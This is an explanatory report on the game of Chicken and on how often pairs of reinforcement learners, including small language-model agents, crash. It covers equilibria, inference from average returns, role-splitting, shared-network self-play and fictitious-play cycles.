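# How often deep reinforcement learners crash in the game of Chicken

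## What is a mutual crash in Chicken, and how often would theory predict one?

Chicken is a game from game theory in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. A driver who goes straight while the other swerves wins. If both swerve, neither wins, but they avoid a crash. If neither swerves, they crash, which is the worst result for both. Political scientists use the game to model nuclear brinkmanship, and biologists study the same structure as the Hawk-Dove game, in which two animals competing for a resource can each fight or back down.

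Computer scientists use Chicken to study what happens when two learning programs adapt to each other. Most of these programs use reinforcement learning, in which they try actions, receive a numerical reward and shift towards the actions that brought high rewards. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network stores what the program has learned. A *mutual crash* is when both players go straight, and the *crash frequency* is the share of rounds, or of whole episodes, that end in one. Few studies count crashes directly. Most publish average scores, so much of the evidence about crashes has to come from theory or be inferred from those averages.

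### Four payoffs and three equilibria

Four payoffs define the game, and Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) label them in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* with the standard letters from research on cooperation. T (temptation) is the payoff for going straight when the other player swerves, R (reward) is what each player gets if both swerve, S (sucker) is the payoff for swerving when the other player goes straight, and P (punishment) is what each gets in a crash. Swerving counts as cooperating and going straight as defecting. The game is Chicken when T > R > S > P.

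This report uses two sets of payoffs as reference points. The *-100 payoffs* come from *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022). Each player gets 0 if both swerve and -100 if they crash, and if only one swerves, the swerver gets -1 and the other gets +1. The *3-2-1-0 payoffs* keep the same order with even spacing. A player gets 3 for going straight when the other swerves (T), 2 if both swerve (R), 1 for swerving when the other goes straight (S), and 0 for a crash. *Elements of Game Theory* (Georgiou, 2015) ranks the same outcomes from 4 down to 1, and subtracting 1 from every payoff doesn't change how to play.

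A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. If both swerve, either player could gain T - R by going straight, so mutual swerving is not an equilibrium. If both go straight and crash, either could gain S - P by swerving, so a crash is not an equilibrium. The two outcomes in which one player goes straight and the other swerves are equilibria, because the first player would drop from T to R by swerving and the second would drop from S to P by going straight. These are the two *pure* equilibria, and neither includes a crash.

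The Prisoner's Dilemma differs from Chicken only in that S and P change places, giving T > R > P > S. Defecting therefore pays more whatever the other player does, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) reports that two agents that each ignore the other's learning end up always defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Chicken, one learns always to defect and the other always to cooperate, and small differences in their starting parameters determine which agent takes which role. Selfish learning therefore explains mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but repeated crashes in Chicken need another explanation, because either agent could do better by swerving.

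Chicken also has a third equilibrium, in which both players randomise. Suppose the co-player (the other agent in the game) goes straight with probability q. Going straight then earns (1 - q)T + qP on average, and swerving earns (1 - q)R + qS. The two are equal when (1 - q)(T - R) = q(S - P), which gives

$$q^* = \frac{T-R}{(T-R)+(S-P)}$$

The numerator is what a player gains by going straight when the other player swerves. The other term in the denominator, S - P, is what a player gains by swerving when the other goes straight. *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas* (Sasidevan and Sinha, 2015) gives the same equilibrium as a probability of swerving, 1 - q*. If both players independently go straight with probability q*, they crash in a fraction q*² of rounds.

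With the -100 payoffs, T - R is 1 and S - P is 99, so q* is 1/100. Each player goes straight in 1% of rounds, and the pair crashes in 0.01% of rounds, or one in ten thousand. With the 3-2-1-0 payoffs, both differences are 1, so q* is 1/2 and the pair crashes in 25% of rounds.

Two players who flip coins crash 25% of the time in either game. This is a useful baseline because untrained agents often behave much like coin-flippers. Lu and colleagues, for instance, start most of their agents from independent random policies centred on 50%, which gives an expected crash frequency of 25% before any learning. With the -100 payoffs, coin-flippers crash 2,500 times as often as players at the mixed equilibrium and lose 25 points a round on average. With the 3-2-1-0 payoffs, coin-flipping is the mixed equilibrium, so a crash frequency of 25% can't distinguish agents that have learned nothing from agents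 that have reached that equilibrium.

Georgiou writes that the equilibria of games like this depend only on the order of the payoffs. That holds for the pure equilibria but not for the mixed one, where the sizes of the gaps decide everything. Researchers have used quite different gaps under the one name. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, keep 3, 2 and 1 but set the crash at -5. In *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a suite of test environments for groups of agents, the payoffs are 5, 3, 2 and 0. *Deep Interactive Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Learning* (2021) has a game in which a driver who goes straight against a swerver earns 8, mutual swerving earns 1, and a crash costs only one point more than swerving alone. The predicted crash frequency runs from almost never to most of the time:

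| Payoffs | T, R, S, P | q* | Crash frequency at the mixed equilibrium | Sum of both payoffs: both swerve / one swerves / crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -100 payoffs (Lu and colleagues) | 1, 0, -1, -100 | 1% | 0.01% | 0 / 0 / -200 |
| Garcia Segura and colleagues | 3, 2, 1, -5 | 14.3% | 2.0% | 4 / 4 / -10 |
| 3-2-1-0 payoffs | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 50% | 25% | 4 / 4 / 0 |
| Leibo and colleagues | 4, 3, 1, 0 | 50% | 25% | 6 / 5 / 0 |
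| *Melting Pot 2.0* | 5, 3, 2, 0 | 50% | 25% | 6 / 7 / 0 |
| *Deep Interactive Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Learning* | 8, 1, 0, -1 | 87.5% | 76.6% | 2 / 8 / -2 |

The percentages follow from the formula; the studies themselves do not set out to test them.

Theory predicts a crash frequency of zero at a pure equilibrium and q* squared at the mixed one. Which to expect depends on whether the two players can change their strategies separately. Going straight has the higher expected payoff when the opponent goes straight less often than q*, and swerving does when the opponent goes straight more often. If both players always change together, these incentives return them to q* from either side. If they can change separately, the mixed equilibrium is unstable. Suppose one player starts to go straight slightly more often than q*. The other now does better by swerving, which makes going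 straight more attractive to the first player, and the pair moves to a pure equilibrium. Similarly, in evolutionary models of Hawk-Dove, one population that plays against itself settles at the mixture, while two populations that only meet each other settle into fixed roles.

Other ways of reasoning about the game predict no crashes with the reference payoffs. A player who only wants the best guaranteed result swerves, because the worst result of swerving is S, which is better than P, the worst result of going straight. Georgiou therefore calls mutual swerving the most conservative outcome. Sasidevan and Sinha reject the Nash approach for symmetric games. They argue that two equally rational players in the same situation should expect to reach the same strategy, so each should choose the probability that gives the highest expected payoff when both use it. In both reference games that means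 always swerving, because a crash is the only outcome that lowers the pair's total. With payoffs of 8, 1, 0 and -1, however, players following this rule would each go straight 37.5% of the time and crash in about 14% of rounds. Two separate learners also seem unlikely to follow it, because neither one's update takes account of a shared choice.

### How the agents learn

A *policy* is the rule an agent uses to choose actions, usually by giving each action a probability. In a single round of Chicken, a policy is just the probability of going straight. In the repeated game, it can also depend on earlier rounds, so two agents could, for example, take turns going straight and never crash.

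In *Q-learning*, the agent keeps an estimate, Q, of the long-run reward from each action. After every experience, it moves that estimate slightly towards the reward it just received plus the best value it expects from then on. Leibo and colleagues use deep Q-learning, where a neural network holds the estimates. In one-round Chicken, Q is roughly a running average of each action's recent rewards. A Q-learner therefore comes to prefer going straight when its co-player has recently gone straight in less than a share q* of rounds, and swerving otherwise. With the -100 payoffs, q* is one round in a hundred.

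An agent that always took the action it rated highest might never learn that it had underrated another. With *epsilon-greedy* choice, the agent picks an action at random with probability epsilon, the *exploration rate*, and otherwise takes the action it rates highest. Leibo and colleagues lower epsilon from 1.0 to 0.1 over training. With two actions, an agent at 1.0 chooses each with equal probability, and at 0.1 it still takes the lower-rated action in 5% of rounds. A *softmax* policy instead gives higher-rated actions higher probability, with a *temperature* that sets how random the choice is.

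*Policy gradient* methods adjust the policy directly, without a table of estimates, in whichever direction raises the expected reward. Chicken is simple enough that Lu and colleagues can calculate that direction exactly instead of estimating it from sampled rounds. The exact calculation includes the penalty for a one-in-ten-thousand crash, weighted by its probability, while an agent that learns from a few hundred samples will probably never experience such a crash. *PPO* (proximal policy optimisation) is a widely used policy gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. Garcia Segura and colleagues use it to train a small language model, whose action is a single generated token that stands for swerve or straight.

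All of these methods were designed for a single agent. An *independent learner*, which many papers call a naive learner, applies them with a co-player present and treats that co-player as a fixed part of the environment. Leibo and colleagues point out that the co-player is also learning, so the agent's environment keeps changing. They let the agents ignore each other's learning and accept this as a realistic kind of bounded rationality. In *opponent shaping*, by contrast, an agent learns while taking into account how its own behaviour changes what the co-player learns.

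In *shared-network self-play*, a single set of weights plays both sides. If the network's input doesn't distinguish the two drivers, it must give both the same probability of going straight. It therefore can't settle into one driver swerving while the other goes straight, and its only possible equilibrium in a single round is the mixed one. With the 3-2-1-0 payoffs, that would mean a crash in a quarter of rounds, whereas two separate learners would be expected to reach zero. The shared network can assign roles if the two sides observe something different, such as a label for each player or a record of an earlier round in which they acted differently.

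A *seed* is one training run with its own random starting point. Chicken needs more seeds than most games because chance decides which agent ends up going straight. Garcia Segura and colleagues ran 5 seeds for most of their experiments but 10 for their pairs of independent learners in Chicken, because each run ended in one of the two pure equilibria and they wanted to estimate how often each occurred.

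### When, and against whom

Papers tend to conflate three crash frequencies. The first is the frequency during training, while both agents are still changing and often still exploring. The second is how often the final policies crash when playing with their training partners, and the third is how often they crash with partners they did not train with.

The crash rate can vary greatly depending on when it is measured and which agents are paired. Suppose two independent learners start by choosing each action with equal probability and finish in a pure equilibrium, where one always goes straight and the other always swerves. They crash in 25% of rounds at the start of training and never crash with each other at the end. But if the agent that always goes straight is paired with an agent from another run that does the same, they crash every time. *Cross-play*, which means testing agents from separate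 training runs together, is used to detect such failures.

Garcia Segura and colleagues report training and final behaviour separately. They plot the share of rounds that ended in each joint outcome during learning, which measures crashes directly, and then have each trained pair play 100 games of 20 rounds. In both cases, agents play only with their training partners. *Melting Pot 2.0* tests agents with other partners. In its Chicken environment, eight players gather coloured resources that push them towards "hawk" (going straight) or "dove" (swerving) before they meet. Newly trained agents play among background bots that always play dove or always play hawk. If choices were all-or-nothing, a trained agent could never crash with a dove bot, and its crash frequency against a hawk bot would equal the rate at which it plays hawk. In the actual environment, the choice is a matter of degree because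 it depends on the mix of resources a player has collected, so counting crashes would require setting a threshold.

*Deep Interactive Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Learning* tests an agent in Chicken against co-players with different tit-for-tat strategies, which respond to its earlier moves. The agent has to work out which strategy it faces. The best approach is to swerve until the co-player swerves too, and then exploit it by timing when to go straight. The crash frequency in this test would partly depend on how quickly the agent identifies its co-player's strategy. It therefore isn't directly comparable with the frequency for two independent learners, and the payoffs also differ.

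### Working back from average returns

A published average return can sometimes reveal the crash frequency exactly. It works when every outcome except the crash gives the two players the same total, which requires T + S = 2R. Let f be the crash frequency, and add up the two players' average payoffs per round. Rounds without a crash contribute 2R each and crashes contribute 2P each, so the sum is (1 - f) × 2R + f × 2P, and

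$$f = \frac{2R - \text{sum of the two average returns}}{2R - 2P}$$

With the -100 payoffs, every outcome but the crash sums to zero, so the crash rate f is -(sum)/200, where the sum adds the two agents' average returns per round. If one agent averages -0.4 and the other -1.6, the sum is -2 and the pair crashed in 1% of rounds. With the 3-2-1-0 payoffs, f is 1 - sum/4, so two agents that average 1.5 each crashed in 25% of rounds. For the payoffs that Garcia Segura and colleagues use, f is (4 - sum)/14. These formulas can't distinguish mutual swerving from turn-taking or fixed roles, but that doesn't affect the crash count.

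The crash frequency can be calculated from the average payoff in both reference games partly by luck, because 2R = T + S in each. Leibo and colleagues count a game as a social dilemma only if 2R > T + S, so that mutual cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other, and the reference games strictly fail this condition. When the two sides are unequal, there are two unknown shares of rounds and only one equation, so the average gives a range of crash frequencies. In the *Melting Pot 2.0* matrix, an average of 3 each could mean that both players always swerved, or that exactly one swerved in six rounds out of seven and they crashed in the other, a crash frequency of 14%. The range is much wider with payoffs of 8, 1, 0 and -1, where an average of 1 each could mean anything from no crashes to crashes in 60% of rounds.

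Even in the reference games, the formula needs both players' returns. One agent's average isn't enough to determine the crash rate, because its gains from going straight can offset part of its losses from crashes. With a crash payoff of -100, an agent averages -0.01 at the mixed equilibrium, where one round in ten thousand is a crash, but it has the same average if it goes straight against a swerver in 99% of rounds and crashes in the other 1%.

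The returns also have to be plain averages per round. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), a founding paper on opponent shaping, reports normalised discounted returns, in which later rounds count for less. If the weights add up to one, the formula still gives a crash frequency, but one weighted towards early rounds. With a discount factor of 0.96 per round, the value Lu and colleagues use in their repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the first 17 rounds carry half the weight. Excluding rounds has a smaller effect. Garcia Segura and colleagues leave out rounds in which a model produced a token that matched neither action (about 1% of actions in Chicken), so a crash frequency calculated from their averages is a share of the valid rounds.

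Lu and colleagues start their agents from random policies and let them update 100 times, but they do not spell out which of those steps their published Chicken scores average over. If the scores cover all 100, the formula gives the crash frequency during training, including the nearly random early play. If they cover only the last step, it gives the crash frequency of the final policies when paired with their training partner.

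## How often do two agents crash when they learn together?

Two independent learners with separate weights almost never crash after training. The best available estimate, for ten trained pairs of language models, is below 0.1% of rounds. The pairs avoid crashes because one agent always goes straight and the other always swerves. A single network that plays both sides can't take different roles in a one-round game, and theory predicts that it will often keep crashing.

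### Why separate learners split into roles

Constant crashing can't last, because either agent would do better by swerving. Both agents could shift towards swerving together and stop at q*, but they split because any difference between them grows.

Let x and y be the two agents' probabilities of going straight, and write K for (T - R) + (S - P). Going straight beats swerving by K(q* - y) for the agent with probability x, and by K(q* - x) for its co-player. In a common model of gradual learning, the replicator dynamics, each agent shifts the log-odds of going straight in proportion to this advantage:

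$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{x}{1-x}=K(q^*-y),\qquad \frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{y}{1-y}=K(q^*-x)$$

Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the gap between the two log-odds changes at rate K(x - y). K is positive in Chicken, so if one agent goes straight slightly more often than its co-player, the gap keeps growing until that agent always goes straight and the co-player always swerves. Close to q*, the difference between x and y grows exponentially at rate (T - R)(S - P)/K, while their average moves back towards q* at the same rate.

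*Fixation and escape times in stochastic game learning* (2011) applies this model to a Hawk-Dove game with q* = 1/2. The two outcomes with one hawk and one dove attract the learners. The mixed equilibrium is a saddle, which learners can approach from one direction but leave in another. Only pairs that start with exactly the same probability of playing hawk end up there. Real agents learn from sampled rounds, and random variation in those rounds would make even equal probabilities diverge.

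### What trained pairs did

*Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* confirms the split in simulation. Its payoffs are 40 for going straight against a swerver, 30 each for mutual swerving, 0 for swerving alone and -30 each for a crash, which give a q* of 25% and a crash frequency of 6.25% at the mixed equilibrium. Each agent has only four parameters. One is the probability that it acts on a prediction of its co-player's move, and the others are its probabilities of swerving after predicting a swerve, after predicting that the co-player will go straight, and when it makes no prediction. All four start close to 50%, so a new pair crashes in about a quarter of rounds.

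After 1,000 learning steps, the naive learners no longer crash. One goes straight and the other swerves, and either agent is equally likely to be the one that goes straight. The paper shows this by plotting the probabilities of the four joint outcomes over 100 runs. The average payoff of 20 each would not show it alone, because with these payoffs the agents could average 20 and still crash in up to one round in six. The agents calculate their expected payoffs exactly and have no neural networks, so the simulation mainly confirms that the theory works without noise.

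Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025), in *Deep Learning Agents Trained for Avoidance Behave Like Hawks and Doves*, found the same split with neural networks and without a payoff matrix. They trained two deep Q-networks on a 64x64 grid, where each agent starts at one edge and has to reach the opposite one. An agent gets a reward for arriving, a large penalty for colliding or leaving the grid on the wrong side, and a small penalty for every frame. Its input is a set of images showing its own position, the other agent's position and its target edge. In one layout the agents start face to face, and in another their paths cross at right angles.

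In both layouts, one agent learned to go straight to its target, while the other learned to step aside when they met head-on and to wait when their paths crossed. Reddi and Vinnicombe had expected the agents to share the burden of avoiding each other equally. Instead, whichever agent happened to find the reward first refined its route into a straight line, and the other then had to learn to avoid it.

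Their payoff analysis has only three levels, because an agent that avoids the other earns the same reward whatever the other does. That makes R equal to S, a borderline case of Chicken. If both avoid, either could still gain by going straight, so both avoiding isn't an equilibrium. q* would be the reward lost by detouring divided by the gap between the best reward and the collision penalty. That is presumably close to zero, since the penalty per frame is small and the collision penalty is large. Reddi and Vinnicombe don't report a collision rate or the number of runs, so their experiment is evidence for the split but not for how often agents crash.

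Garcia Segura and colleagues provide much better numbers. They trained pairs of agents built on gemma-2-2b-it, a small language model from Google, for 200 to 300 rounds of PPO updates. Each agent saw the payoffs and the outcome of the previous round, and both updated after every 20-round episode. All ten runs ended in a pure equilibrium, and across them each player averaged 2.00 per round after training. Those averages add up to 4, which means a crash frequency of zero under their payoffs.

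The published averages are rounded to two decimals, so their true sum could be as low as 3.99. That allows a crash frequency of up to 0.07%, or about 14 crashes in the 20,000 test rounds. Ten pairs playing the mixed equilibrium would have crashed in 2.0% of rounds and averaged 1.86 each, so the data clearly rule out that equilibrium. The estimate covers only play after training. The paper plots joint outcomes but gives no figures for crashes before roles settle.

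The averages come with a margin of ±0.58, which looks large enough to undermine this conclusion, but it doesn't. The margin reflects which player went straight in which run. If one player earns 3 and the other 1, their sum is 4 whichever way round they are, so the variation cancels out. An average of 2.00 also implies that the roles fell five runs each way. (The text calls 0.58 a standard deviation and the table calls it a 95% confidence interval. Five runs near 3 and five near 1 have a standard deviation of about 1, so the table is probably right.)

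A follow-up experiment shows how small the initial difference can be. Garcia Segura and colleagues gave one of two naive learners a running count of the outcomes so far in the episode. That agent ended up going straight in four runs out of five, but the extra information may not be the reason. Its co-player had been inclined to swerve from the start, and in 40% of the first rounds the better-informed agent was already going straight against a swerver.

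They then changed the letters for the co-player's two actions from S and G to N and M. The model has built-in preferences between letters, and the roles were now reversed in 46% of the first rounds. The better-informed agent swerved in every run and earned 1.00 against its co-player's 3.00. The arbitrary choice of letters determined who went straight but had little effect on the crash frequency, which, calculated with the formula, was 0.14% with the original letters and zero with the new ones.

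Counting these variants, all 20 runs with naive learners ended in a split. This is good evidence that splitting is the usual result, but it doesn't rule out occasional failures. If each run had a 10% chance of failing to split, all 20 would still split 12% of the time.

In *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026) had pairs of agents play Chicken for 50,000 rounds. The payoffs were 0 for mutual swerving, +1 and -1 when one player swerved, and -10 each for a crash, so q* is 10%. Some agents were ordinary Q-learners, and others were Q-learners modelled on human psychology, which weigh losses more heavily than gains. When the agents had no memory of earlier rounds, most pairs settled into roles, but in a few unstable pairings one agent swerved about 95% of the time and the other about half the time. If those choices were independent, these pairs would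 have crashed in about 2.5% of rounds, compared with 1% at the mixed equilibrium.

In the same experiments, a pair of non-learning agents crashed in every round, and each lost 10 points per round. This type of agent knows the payoffs. For each of its own actions, it works out the co-player's best reply, then picks the action with the best result. It expects a co-player to swerve if it goes straight and to go straight if it swerves, so it goes straight. The same agent did very well against learners, because they adapted to it. Experience therefore seems to get a pair out of the crash, and knowing the payoffs isn't enough if each player assumes the other will give way.

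### Agents that remember earlier rounds

Agents with a memory can avoid crashes without fixed roles. When Waldner and colleagues let their agents base their choices on the last two rounds, some pairs still settled into roles, but in other pairs each agent swerved about 80% or about 60% of the time. If the agents chose independently at those rates, they would crash in 4% or 16% of rounds, losing an average of 0.4 or 1.6 points each per round.

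Both learners' average rewards, however, converged to about 0 in two of the three versions of the experiment, which differed in how the human-like agents judged gains and losses. With these payoffs, the crash frequency is the sum of the two average rewards divided by -20, so rewards near 0 mean that crashes were rare. The agents must have used memory to coordinate when each went straight, perhaps by taking turns. The exact crash frequency is harder to determine, because an average of -0.05 each would still mean crashes in 0.5% of rounds.

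Meylahn and Janssen (2022), in *Limiting Dynamics for Q-Learning with Memory One in Symmetric Two-Player, Two-Action Games*, used computer algebra to find every pair of pure strategies that can be an equilibrium when both players remember only the previous round. They studied the Prisoner's Dilemma, Hawk-Dove and the Stag Hunt, in which two hunters do best by cooperating but each can play safe alone. The only pair that can be an equilibrium in all three games is the one in which both players follow *win-stay, lose-shift*.

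In Chicken, win-stay, lose-shift means repeating your last action if the co-player swerved and changing it if the co-player went straight. Two players who follow this rule and start by swerving will keep swerving. If one of them goes straight, it earns T in that round and goes straight again. The other player, having just lost, also goes straight, and they crash, which works as a one-round punishment. Both then switch to swerving and stay there.

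This is an equilibrium only if the players care enough about the future. Suppose a payoff in the next round is worth δ times as much as the same payoff now. Then δ must be at least (T - R)/(R - P) to deter a player from going straight, and at least (S - P)/(R - P) for a player to go through with the punishment instead of swerving. With the 3-2-1-0 payoffs, both thresholds are 0.5. With the -100 payoffs, the second is 0.99, because crashing is so much worse than swerving. A pair that reaches this equilibrium crashes once after each slip and otherwise never. Meylahn and Janssen's list of possible equilibria doesn't show how often learners reach each one, so we can't calculate an overall crash frequency from it.

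### One network on both sides

In shared-network self-play, x and y are always equal unless the network can tell the two sides apart, so no gap between them can grow. Both move towards q*, and the pair keeps crashing in q*² of rounds. With Garcia Segura and colleagues' payoffs, that would be 2.0%, compared with less than 0.1% for their separately trained pairs.

Starting from the same weights isn't enough to cause this. In Garcia Segura and colleagues' study, both agents began as the same pretrained model and, in the main experiment, used the same letters for their actions. They still split, because each agent then updated its own copy.

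*Calibration of Shared Equilibria in General Sum Partially Observable Markov Games* (2020) gives a more general version of the argument. Agents that share weights are in effect playing against themselves, so each update improves the policy against its current self. Under certain conditions, these improvements end close to a symmetric equilibrium, where the policy is a best reply to itself. In Chicken, this depends on small updates. The best reply to a network that always swerves is to go straight, and the best reply to one that always goes straight is to swerve, so a network that jumped to the best reply at each update would alternate between never crashing and always crashing.

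The prediction of q*² also assumes that the training algorithm credits each driver's reward only to that driver's own action. The alternative is to calculate how the shared weights affect one driver's reward through both drivers' actions. *Best Response Shaping* (2024) includes a proof that, in symmetric games, this second method is equivalent to self-play in which the two sides share their rewards. With either set of reference payoffs, a driver's expected payoff is then

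$$V(x)=R-x^2(R-P)$$

This falls whenever x rises, so the network learns to always swerve and the crash frequency goes to zero. Two training programs that both use "self-play" could therefore produce different crash frequencies, 25% and zero, with the same 3-2-1-0 payoffs.

Q-learning with epsilon-greedy exploration gives another answer. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) analyses a Q-learner that plays against a copy of its current policy. Suppose the network rates swerving higher, so both sides swerve except when exploration makes one of them go straight, which happens with probability ε/2. The average advantage of swerving is then

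$$\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)(R-T)+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}(S-P)$$

In Chicken, the formula is negative as long as ε/2 is below q*, so the estimate for going straight catches up and both agents switch to it together. They crash, the estimate drops, and both switch back. In the Stag Hunt, the paper's example, the formula is positive when exploration is low, so mutual cooperation can last.

A rough balance gives the crash frequency. Both estimates hover near R, because swerving almost always meets another swerver. Exploratory rounds pull the estimate for going straight up towards T, and crashes pull it down towards P. The two pulls cancel when

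$$f\approx\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\cdot\frac{T-R}{R-P}$$

With the 3-2-1-0 payoffs and an exploration rate of 0.1, the calculated crash rate is 2.5%, a tenth of the rate at the mixed equilibrium. The calculation assumes small updates and a simple table of estimates. A deep Q-network that also learns from stored older rounds could behave differently.

All of these figures for shared networks come from theory. Garcia Segura and colleagues, Reddi and Vinnicombe, and Waldner and colleagues all gave the two players separate weights, so their experiments don't test the prediction. Such a test would be easy to run, and its result would be relevant to real systems. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025) gives the example of self-driving cars that run the same software and may therefore have to act alike.

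In repeated play, such cars can break the tie if they remember the previous round, because the network can randomise until the two sides act differently. If each side goes straight with probability q until then, the expected number of crashes before the tie breaks is q/(2(1 - q)). At q = 1/2, that is half a crash for the whole game, however long it lasts.

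## What happens while both agents are still learning?

Agents that learn separately start without roles and can crash many times before they settle into them. How long this period lasts depends mostly on how similar the agents are and how much each changes at every update.

Each agent learns from a co-player who is also changing, a problem researchers call *non-stationarity*. In Chicken, an agent can learn correctly from its recent rounds that going straight brings more reward than swerving, while its co-player is learning the same thing. *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues, 2017) points out that non-stationarity removes any guarantee that independent Q-learners will converge, although they often do well in practice.

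### Two agents in lockstep

Two identical agents that always choose the best reply to the co-player's last move crash in half of all rounds, under any Chicken payoffs. If both swerved in the last round, both now go straight and crash. Each then swerves in reply to the other going straight, and the cycle repeats. With a crash payoff of -100, each agent loses 50 points a round on average, twice as much as a coin-flipper.

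If one agent goes straight in the first round while the other swerves, neither has a reason to change, and they never crash. So if the agents pick their first actions by coin flip, half of all pairs start with the same action and crash every second round forever, while the other half never crash. The average over many seeds is 25%, the same as for agents that have learned nothing, so the difference is visible only in individual runs.

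Replying only to the last round is an extreme form of forgetting. In *fictitious play*, an old game-theory model of learning, each player replies to the co-player's whole record. The player counts how often the co-player has taken each action, adds starting weights for its own initial expectations, and treats the resulting shares as the co-player's fixed probabilities. In Chicken, it goes straight when the co-player's share for going straight is below q*.

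Suppose two fictitious players with the -100 payoffs both start with a weight of 0.5 on swerving and none on going straight. Each expects the other to swerve, so both go straight and crash in round 1. Each then estimates the chance that the other will go straight at well above 1%, so both swerve until that estimate drops below 1%. They then go straight and crash again in round 101, and the same happens in rounds 201 and 301.

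Each player goes straight in 1% of rounds, as in the mixed equilibrium. But they always do so in the same rounds, so they crash in 1% of rounds instead of 0.01%. Each loses an average of 1 point a round, a hundred times the loss at the mixed equilibrium. Each player's record of the other still matches the mixed equilibrium, because it includes how often the co-player went straight but not when.

| How the two agents play | Crash frequency, -100 payoffs | Crash frequency, 3-2-1-0 payoffs |
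|---|---|---|
| Reply to the last round, identical start | 50% | 50% |
| Reply to the past average, identical start | 1% | 50% |
| Mixed equilibrium | 0.01% | 25% |
| Fixed roles | 0% | 0% |

*Learning Mixed Equilibria* (Fudenberg and Kreps, 1992) gives the original example of this failure. The game is a version of the battle of the sexes, in which two players do well only in two of the outcomes, and each prefers a different one. With identical starting weights, the players miss both outcomes and earn zero in every round, while their estimates of each other converge to the mixed equilibrium.

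Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Learning and Equilibrium*, give a simpler version. Each player earns 1 if the two choose different actions and 0 if they choose the same one. Each starts with a weight of 1 on the other playing A and √2 on the other playing B, so both expect B and play A. The weight on A then rises to 2, and both switch to B. They keep alternating together, earning 0 each round. The square root rules out exact ties.

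The same argument applies to Chicken. A fictitious player's choices depend only on T - R and S - P, the gains from choosing correctly against each action, and in Chicken and both examples the best reply is the action the co-player isn't taking. But in Chicken only half of the matching outcomes are bad, because both players swerving is fine.

Both papers treat the example as a problem with the learning model. Fudenberg and Kreps doubt that players would ignore a pattern this striking. Fudenberg and Levine similarly argue that assuming the co-player's behaviour is fixed is a reasonable first guess, but they don't expect players to keep that assumption once it obviously fails.

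A Q-learner would probably escape the 1% cycle because it averages its own rewards and doesn't count the co-player's actions. After a few rounds in lockstep, it would have lost 100 points every time it went straight, so it would value going straight at about -100. It wouldn't go straight again after a hundred rounds of swerving unless random exploration gave it new evidence. The fictitious-play cycle is therefore a poor forecast for deep Q-learning, but it is still a good reason not to infer the crash frequency from how often each agent goes straight.

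### What ends the lockstep

Once one fictitious player goes straight while the other swerves, both repeat those choices forever. Fudenberg and Kreps show that once fictitious players play a strict equilibrium, meaning one where either player would lose by changing alone, they keep playing it. Both pure equilibria in Chicken are strict. After such a round, the swerver expects more aggression from its co-player, and the other player expects less, so each has even more reason to repeat its choice.

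Only some small differences between the players end the crashes. In the example above, a player with a starting weight of 0.7 instead of 0.5 would still go straight in rounds 1, 101 and 201, so the crashes would continue. With a weight of 1.5, it would go straight in round 100 while its co-player swerved, and the pair would never crash again. A difference in payoffs can also end the crashes. If one player lost 101 points in a crash instead of 100, that player would still be swerving in round 101 when the other went straight. This fits a remark by Fudenberg and Kreps that their example depends on special payoffs. In two-player, two-action games with generic payoffs, the actions of players using fictitious play become uncorrelated in the long run.

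Randomness also helps players coordinate. If both players start with a weight of exactly 1 on swerving, they are indifferent in round 100. If they then break the tie with coin flips, they have an even chance of choosing differently and settling into roles. In *stochastic fictitious play*, players choose their better action with high probability instead of certainty, much like a softmax policy. Fudenberg and Levine report a proof by Benaïm and Hirsch (1999) that, in two-action games with two pure equilibria, this process settles close to one of those equilibria.

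That proof assumes each new round counts for less as the record grows. Deep learners usually keep a fixed learning rate, so new rounds keep their weight while the influence of old ones fades. Limited memory may make the lockstep harder to escape. Sela and Herreiner (1999), in *Fictitious Play in Coordination Games*, find that players with unlimited memory almost surely coordinate with copies of themselves, while players with limited memory may fail. The agents that reply only to the last round are the extreme case of limited memory.

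Crashes also depend on when the players update. Berger (2006) notes that players update simultaneously in most later work, but took turns in the original version of fictitious play. In the Chicken example, taking turns would prevent even the first crash. The first player goes straight, the second responds by swerving, and both keep those roles.

### Step size and batch size

Deep learners change their probabilities gradually, which gives differences between them time to grow. In the log-odds model from the previous section, each agent changes its log-odds at every update by a step size times the current advantage of going straight. With the 3-2-1-0 payoffs, a step size of 0.2 and both agents near 50%, the gap between their probabilities of going straight grows by 10% per update. A gap of 0.1 percentage points becomes a gap of 50 points after roughly 70 updates. Starting with a gap a million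 times smaller would add only about 145 updates.

In this model, the crash rate would stay near 25% for most of the learning period and then drop steeply. After nearly 50 of the 70 updates, one agent goes straight 55% of the time and the other 45%, so they still crash in 24.75% of rounds.

Large steps can prolong the lockstep. If the same model has a step size of 20 and both agents start out almost always swerving, each update moves both agents' probability of driving straight from about 0.005% to about 99.995% or back, so they crash in about half of all rounds. At these extremes, a difference in log-odds barely changes what the agents do, so the gap between them grows by less than 0.2% per update. The gap takes about 3,400 updates to grow 500-fold, compared with 65 at the smaller step size. Agents that start near 50% would usually split before this cycle began, because even a small difference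 has a large effect there.

Unequal learning rates break the symmetry at once and affect which agent ends up in which role. If both agents start with a 50% chance of going straight and q* is 1%, both should swerve more. The faster learner drops below 1% first, and from then on its co-player does better by going straight. With small steps, the slower learner therefore gets the better role. If both start below q*, the faster learner gets it.

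Larger batches make the agents more alike because they reduce sampling noise. An agent that observes a co-player that swerves half the time will typically misestimate that rate by about 11 percentage points after 20 rounds, but by only about 1 point after 2,000. If the gap between the agents grows 10% per update, a gap that starts ten times smaller needs about 24 more updates to reach the same size. Each update now uses a hundred times as many rounds, so the number of crashes before the split would rise much more than the number of updates.

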